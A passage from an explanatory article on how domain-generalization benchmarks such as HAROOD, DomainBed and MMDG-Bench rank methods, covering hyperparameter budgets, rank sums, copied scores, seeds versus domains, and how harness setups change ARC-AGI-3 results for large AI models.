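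Picking the best method separately for each test overstates performance, because the choice relies on the target results. MBCD, for example, had the best score on kitchen actions from video and sound but scored below ERM on motor faults. MOOSA's lead over ERM doesn't depend on such picking, since its mean was higher in all ten multi-source comparisons in the main tables, by 3.5 points on average. These comparisons cover four combinations of inputs for each of the two action datasets, plus motor faults and sentiment.

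Chance could still explain the smaller leads. On the human, animal and cartoon dataset, MOOSA led ERM by 2.0 points, but their scores had standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.6 points across random seeds, so Dong and colleagues consider the gap comparable to noise. However, MOOSA ranked first or second with all three seeds and ERM ranked between fifth and seventh, so the lead is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

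The stronger evidence for their conclusion comes from changing the backbone. They reran five of the methods on the two action datasets with Transformer networks for video and sound. MOOSA scored below ERM on both, by 1.1 points on kitchen actions and 0.9 on the other dataset. The best specialized methods beat ERM by only 0.7 and 1.5 points.

Changing the backbone also changed ERM's scores more than most methods did. With Transformers, ERM gained 5.8 points on humans, animals and cartoons and lost 3.8 on kitchen actions. CLIP, without any training on the source domains, reached 91.1% on humans, animals and cartoons, 20 points above the best trained method, though such a score doesn't measure learning from the sources, as the earlier discussion of pretraining explains. On the human domain, CLIP even scored above the target-trained model, 93.8% to 92.8%, so a target-trained score is an upper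 limit only for the network that produced it.

Dong and colleagues did not rerun the motor-fault test with Transformers. That test used a four-layer CNN on vibration and sound signals, which is closer to a typical activity recognizer than a video network is. Its 8-point gain and the 11-point gain with HAROOD's small network suggest that specialized methods can still help with sensor data and small models. The general claim that these methods barely beat ERM holds best for images and video with large pretrained networks.

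### Turning accuracies into a ranking

The way a benchmark combines scores can change which method wins, even when the predictions are identical. HAROOD ranks the 16 methods on each task and adds up the ranks, because its tasks differ so much in difficulty that averaging accuracies could mislead.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90.2% | 85.1% | 30.0% | 68.4% | 4 |
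| Method B | 90.0% | 85.0% | 40.0% | 71.7% | 5 |

A wins by rank because it is ahead on two tasks, by margins that a different random seed could reverse. B wins by average because of its large lead on the third task. Ranks leave out the size of a difference, while one hard or unstable dataset can determine which method has the best average, as Colored MNIST does in DomainBed. Six of HAROOD's 11 combinations of scenario and dataset test on new people, so if each combination counts once, the overall ranking favors methods that do well on new people. A company whose users move their sensors around should look only at the position test.

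The choice of score also matters, especially when some classes are much more common than others. Lu and colleagues find that F1 scores largely agree with accuracies, but they tested this on DSADS, where all activities are equally common and the two measures should agree anyway. The comparison would be more informative on recordings of ordinary life, in which people sit for hours and climb stairs for seconds.

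In MMDG-Bench, the choice of measure changed the ranking of methods. On sentiment, ERM ranked fifth of nine by accuracy and third by F1. An overall score can also hide a failure on one class. On cartoons, MOOSA had the second-best accuracy, 54.8%, but recognized only 3.2% of the drinking clips. RNA-Net had a slightly lower accuracy, 53.6%, but recognized 25.4% of them.

Dong and colleagues also tested what happens when an input fails, a realistic problem for wearables with several sensors. In one motor-fault test, they trained on one operating condition and tested on another. MBCD had the best score with both inputs, 63.3%, but fell to 16.2% without the sound signal. RNA-Net rose from 56.1% to 67.6% without it, higher than any method had scored with both. A factory with unreliable microphones that relied on a ranking made on complete data would choose the worst of the nine methods for its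 conditions. Such tests need little extra computation because a benchmark can run them on the networks it has already trained.

### The same model under two setups

The setup also affects scores in tests of general-purpose AI models, which usually run inside software that manages their memory and passes on their actions. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments by acting in them. On November 17, 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

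ARC Prize had described the two setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, when it tested an earlier model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the adapted one, the software preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapted one, at a cost of $19,000.

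The choice of setup can also reverse a ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup ("Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka", Mowshowitz, November 2026), which put it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In the results table its score is 97.72%, presumably also from an adapted setup, and it is behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

Both comparisons are fair in a sense. The standard setup gives every model the same software, while the adapted one runs each model as its developer intended. Unlike oracle selection, adapting the setup gives the model no information about the test. The adapted score is more useful to a company that will run a model in its developer's software. A company that plans to swap models within its own software will get results closer to the standard score.

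## Growth and comparability: what more methods, datasets and domains do to the rankings

When someone adds a method, a dataset or a domain to a benchmark, somebody has to train more networks, and some of the published scores may stop being comparable with the new ones. The number of networks is a simple product:

$$\text{networks}=\text{methods}\times\text{backbones}\times\text{target domains}\times\text{settings}\times\text{seeds}$$

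HAROOD has 46 target domains, because nine of its 11 tests have four domains each and the other two have five. Testing 16 methods with two backbones, 20 settings and three seeds on each domain requires training 16 × 2 × 46 × 20 × 3 = 88,320 networks. The table applies the same formula to four possible additions.

| Addition to HAROOD | Networks to train | Do the old scores still compare with the new ones? |
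|---|---|---|
| One method | 5,520 | Yes |
| One backbone | 44,160 | Yes |
| One dataset with four domains | 7,680 | Yes, but the overall ranking can change |
| A fifth domain in a four-domain test | 9,600 | No |

Adding a domain is awkward because it changes the existing tasks. A fifth group of people becomes a new target, but also a source for the four old targets. The 7,680 networks already used in that test were trained without the new group, so their scores come from a harder task with fewer sources.

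The number of source domains can greatly affect scores. In Dong and colleagues' motor-fault test, the nine methods scored between 70.6% and 83.9% on the fourth operating condition after training on the other three. After training on the first condition alone, they scored between 1.75% and 18.14%.

Leave-one-domain-out validation, the selection rule that HAROOD skips, further multiplies the number of networks to train because it needs an extra one for every pair of domains. With D domains, each setting needs D(D + 1)/2 networks instead of D, which would raise HAROOD's total from 88,320 to 230,400. The rule makes most sense with many domains, but that is also when it requires the most training. A dataset with 14 domains would need 105 networks per setting instead of 14.

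### What researchers cut

Most teams can't train tens of thousands of networks, and the number of settings is the easiest factor to cut. Wang, Grigsby and Qi (2023) cut it the most in *PGrad*. Their method, also called PGrad, trains briefly on one source domain after another, finds the main directions in which the weights moved, and updates the network along them.

| Study | Settings per method and target | Repeats | Networks per method and target |
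|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed | 20 | Whole search, three times | 60 |
| HAROOD | 20 | Every setting, three times | 60 |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 | Three runs each | 15 |
| Dong and colleagues | 11 | Two more seeds for the winner | 13 |
| Yu and colleagues | 10 | Two more seeds for the winner | 12 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 | Whole search, three times | 6 |

Chen and colleagues give time and resources as their reason. Their DomainBed experiments still took 1,260 runs and about ten days on four GPUs, so 20 settings would have taken about 40 days. They concede that the methods may not have reached their full potential, but write that the limit "applies equally to all algorithms, ensuring a fair comparison".

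The limit is equal in the number of trials but not in its effect. Suppose a share q of a method's possible settings works well. If researchers draw n settings at random, the chance that at least one is good is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

| Random settings tried | Sensitive method (q = 5%) | Tolerant method (q = 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 94% |
| 5 | 23% | 76% |
| 2 | 10% | 44% |

Cutting the search from 20 settings to five reduces the sensitive method's chance of finding a good setting by almost two thirds and the tolerant method's by about a quarter, which can reverse their ranking. Suppose both methods score 70% with a bad setting, while with a good one the sensitive method scores 84% and the tolerant method 78%. With 20 trials, the sensitive method leads on average, 79.0% to 78.0%. With five, it trails, 73.2% to 76.1%. This calculation assumes that the selection rule picks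 a good setting whenever the search includes one, which source-only rules often fail to do.

The experiments of Chen and colleagues suggest that their method, CMA, is sensitive to the strengths of its penalties. CMA adds two penalties to ERM's loss, one for differences between domains in the loss's gradients and one for differences in its second derivatives. In separate experiments, they trained only the last layer, which made it practical to try all 49 combinations of seven strengths for each penalty. The best pair was 10 and 1,000 on one dataset, 5,000 and 100 on another, and 5,000 and 1 on a third. Five random draws are few for searching such a space.

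Chen and colleagues also compared CMA with HGP, an earlier method that penalizes similar differences, and expected the two to perform alike. With five settings tried for each method and target data used for selection, CMA scored 62.5% on Colored MNIST and HGP scored 55.8%. On the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita, CMA scored 38.4% and HGP 29.6%. The possible reasons they give for the gap include the uncertainty of the search and differences in how the two methods calculate and schedule their penalties.

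A team can make up for a small number of trials by narrowing the range it draws from, which raises q. Wang and colleagues did this deliberately, fixing the batch size and both learning rates and varying only dropout and weight decay. This is sensible if the fixed values come from experience with other data. But the count of six networks leaves out the work of finding those values, and Wang and colleagues don't say which data they used to conclude that one learning rate "works consistently well on each dataset".

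A ranking made with five trials is still useful to someone who can run only five. It compares methods at a different budget from a ranking made with 20, so the number of trials belongs next to the score. If researchers keep the results of all 20 trials, they can also calculate what each method would have scored on average with one, two or ten, without training anything new. Readers can then see whether two methods swap ranks as the budget grows.

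### MLDG, a suspected casualty

MLDG looks badly tuned in HAROOD. In the later-time test on EMG gestures, it scored 25.4%, 24.1% and 25.8% with the three window lengths, while every other method scored above 50%. It also stayed below 29% with the small, medium and large versions of another network. Lu and colleagues suspect that their limited grid didn't include good settings for MLDG with a convolutional network, but they also cite MLDG as an example of a method that often underperforms in activity recognition.

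Evidence from other data supports their suspicion. On DomainBed's leaderboard, which tries 20 random hyperparameter settings per method in each repeat, MLDG averages 63.6% over five image datasets and ERM 63.3%. The low EMG scores are also less independent than they look, because HAROOD's three repeats all use the same settings. If the grid has no good setting for MLDG, none of the repeats can include one. DomainBed draws new settings for each repeat, so its three repeats cover up to 60.

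A coding fault would produce the same pattern, and a wider search could help tell the two explanations apart. With 59 random settings, there is a 95% chance that at least one falls in a region covering 5% of the range. Running them once on a single EMG target would add only 59 networks to the 88,320. If all 59 failed, a fault in the code would be the more likely cause.

### Leaderboards that mix sources

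Teams also save computing time by copying their rivals' scores from earlier papers. The old leaderboard that Yu and colleagues compare with their new ones combines scores from several sources. The results for SWAD and Fishr come from the papers that introduced those methods, and the results for the other eight methods come from DomainBed's code repository. There must be a fourth source, because the leaderboard includes scores on NICO++, a dataset that is newer than SWAD.

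Copied scores depend on the conditions under which the methods were originally trained. On the old leaderboard, SWAD scores 46.5% on DomainNet and ERM scores 40.9%. SWAD's score comes from training for 15,000 steps, while DomainBed's default is 5,000. Yu and colleagues found that the loss was still falling at 5,000 steps. When they trained every method for 15,000, SWAD's lead over ERM shrank from 5.6 points to 3.6. They had also changed the pretrained weights, so the extra steps may explain only part of the difference.

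Wang and colleagues compare their own results with scores that match DomainBed's leaderboard. Plain PGrad ranks first among the 11 methods they count, averaging 64.7% against 64.5% for CORAL. Two teams running the same baseline can differ by that much. ERM has 66.5% on OfficeHome in the leaderboard, but Yu and colleagues got 65.5% when they ran it with the same kind of network and weights. A one-point difference on one of five datasets changes the average by 0.2 points, which equals PGrad's lead over CORAL. PGrad's best variant leads ERM by 2.4 points, which is harder to explain by such differences.

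If a team can't rerun every competing method, it can at least rerun ERM and report each gain over its own ERM run. A reader could then see how much of a lead comes from the team's setup.

### Rank sums depend on who else is entered

HAROOD's rank sums keep one very hard task from deciding the overall order, but adding a method can change the order of the methods already ranked. The invented example below starts with only two methods, A and B.

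| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Rank sum, A and B only | Rank sum, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 70 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 79 | 79 | 80 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 75 | | 8 |
| D | 59 | 59 | 74 | | 11 |

A's ranks on the three tasks sum to 4 and B's to 5, so A leads. Adding C and D puts B ahead, 5 to 6, although A and B are unchanged and C and D are far worse on average. C and D both beat A on the third task, which moves A from second to fourth there and adds two to its total.

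The same thing happens with real scores. The table uses Yu and colleagues' results with one set of self-supervised weights, MoCo-v2. They rank methods by average accuracy, so the rank sums here are recalculated from their results.

| | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | NICO++ | DomainNet | Rank sum, these two only | Rank sum, all ten methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 83.0 | 76.5 | 57.4 | 71.2 | 36.3 | 7 | 39 |
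| Fishr | 82.8 | 75.4 | 58.7 | 71.0 | 39.3 | 8 | 37 |

GroupDRO beats Fishr on three of the five datasets, so it ranks higher when only those two are compared. When all ten methods are ranked, it falls below Fishr, mostly because several other methods score between the two on DomainNet.

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016), in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?*, criticized significance tests based on mean ranks because whether they find a significant difference between methods A and B can depend on which other methods are in the comparison. They recommend tests that use only the scores of the two methods being compared.

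Plain averages don't have this problem, since adding C and D doesn't change the averages of A and B, but a single dataset can dominate an average. On the old leaderboard, GroupDRO's average is 2.0 points below ERM's, and about three quarters of that gap comes from DomainNet.

New datasets affect both kinds of ranking. The next table ranks the nine methods of Dong and colleagues by rank sum, first on their two action datasets (video and sound) and then with the motor-fault and sentiment tests added.

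| Tests included | MOOSA | MBCD | SimMMDG | CMRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two action datasets | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Plus motor faults | 1st | 4th | 2nd | 3rd |
| Plus sentiment | 1st | 5th | 3rd | 2nd |

MBCD falls from second to fifth because it came last on motor faults and eighth on sentiment. On a benchmark that covered only action videos, it would have looked like a good choice. This kind of drop is useful to readers because the new tests provide information about MBCD that the old ones lacked, whereas a drop caused by adding weak methods provides none. When a method moves down a growing leaderboard, readers need to know which of these happened.

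### Why more seeds can't replace more domains

If a paper claims that a method works better in new places or on new people, its sample size is the number of places or people tested. Retraining the method with another seed shows how much its score varies by chance in training, but it adds no places or people to the sample.

Suppose one method's lead over another varies from domain to domain with a standard deviation of σ_D, and from seed to seed with a standard deviation of σ_S. With D domains and S seeds, the standard error of the average lead is roughly

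$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_D^2}{D}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{D\,S}}$$

Extra seeds shrink only the second term. If σ_D is 4 points and σ_S is 1.5, four domains with three seeds each give a standard error of 2.05 points. Using thirty seeds per domain lowers it only to 2.00 and takes ten times the training. Using twelve domains with one seed each lowers it to 1.23 and requires the same number of networks as the first design.

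Wang and colleagues' Terra Incognita results show the difference. The dataset's four domains are camera locations. PGrad-BMix, a variant of PGrad, splits each batch into smaller ones and blends pairs of training images.

| Location held out | PGrad | PGrad-BMix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.2% | 61.2% | +10.0 |
| 38 | 43.4% | 45.7% | +2.3 |
| 43 | 60.0% | 58.2% | −1.8 |
| 46 | 41.3% | 37.9% | −3.4 |
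| Average | 49.0% | 50.7% | +1.7 |

The paper gives uncertainties of 0.3 and 0.6 points for the two averages, based on three repeats, so a lead of 1.7 looks solid. But the lead varies across locations with a standard deviation of 6.0, which gives it a standard error of 3.0 over four locations. The variant did much better at one location and worse at two, so we can't predict from these results which method would do better at a fifth.

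Even the figure of 3.0 is rough, because the four networks share most of their training data and the locations are not a random sample of the places where people put cameras. Similarly, the wearables dataset DSADS has 9,120 windows, but its sample size for a claim about new wearers is eight people.

Seeds still have a use, because they reveal unstable training, such as MMD's on DomainNet.

### Ways to grow without losing comparability

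The simplest protection is to number each version of a benchmark, fix its datasets, domains and search ranges, and print the version with every score. Rerunning a few reference methods on each new version then shows roughly how far scores have moved. For HAROOD, rerunning three of the 16 methods would mean training about 16,500 networks instead of 88,320. Their results couldn't be used to convert the other 13 methods' old scores, since a new source domain may help some methods more than others.

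Some additions don't require retraining. If the developers save the networks they selected, they can score them on a new group of people without adding that group to the sources. The old scores stay valid, and the developers only need to run the networks on the new data to add a test domain. The new group doesn't improve the training data, but that is a reasonable sacrifice where the main shortage is test domains.

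A small mandatory core of tests would reduce the computation needed to enter a new method. In HAROOD, the core could be one test from each of the four scenarios: new people and new positions on DSADS, later time on PAMAP2, and the new-dataset test. This would cut the target domains from 46 to 17 and the networks trained per method from 5,520 to 2,040. The 16 existing methods already have results on every test, so the developers can check in advance how closely the core ranking matches the full one. Researchers might tune their methods to the core, so occasional full runs would still be necessary.

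Releasing the log of every run, with its settings, source accuracy and target accuracy, helps with almost every problem in this section. Others can then recalculate the ranking with averages or ranks, for a smaller budget, or for only the scenarios they care about. Anyone who adds a method has to train only that method. The logs can't make old and new results comparable after the source domains change. They also show which settings do best on the targets, so the benchmark has to fix its search ranges before releasing them.

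Early stopping reduces the computing needed for the search itself. Researchers can train all 20 settings for a quarter of the usual time, continue with the best ten to the halfway point, and finish only the best five. This uses as much computing as ten full runs. With the computing saved, they could try 40 settings, which would raise the sensitive method's chance of finding a good one from 64% to 87%. They would have to judge the unfinished runs by source accuracy only.

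However, early stopping is unfair to methods whose penalties start late in training. Chen and colleagues switch on CMA's penalties only after a set number of steps. On a dataset of celebrity faces they waited 4,000 steps, and accuracy on the worst-served group rose noticeably at about that point. The best setting for Fishr on the same dataset waited 12,000 steps. A search that dropped settings before the penalties started would be comparing versions of ERM. A benchmark could let researchers declare the earliest step at which their method may be judged, and count the extra training against the method's budget.

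Comparing each method directly with ERM avoids the problem with rank sums. For each method, the benchmark reports the difference from ERM on every target domain, the average difference and the number of wins. A sign test then gives the probability of a result at least that lopsided if each comparison were a coin toss. Over HAROOD's 11 tests, a method would have to beat ERM on at least ten to pass the usual 5% threshold, because nine or more wins, or nine or more losses, happen by chance 6.5% of the time. Even ten wins would be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests, since several tests reuse the same people.

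If 15 methods are each compared against ERM and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one reaches ten wins or ten losses by luck is about 16%, so the threshold should be stricter when there are more methods. Pairwise results also don't always produce a single order, because A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, each on most tasks. A company choosing between two methods doesn't need a single order and can compare the two on the domains most like its own. The differences between them stay the same however many methods join the leaderboard.
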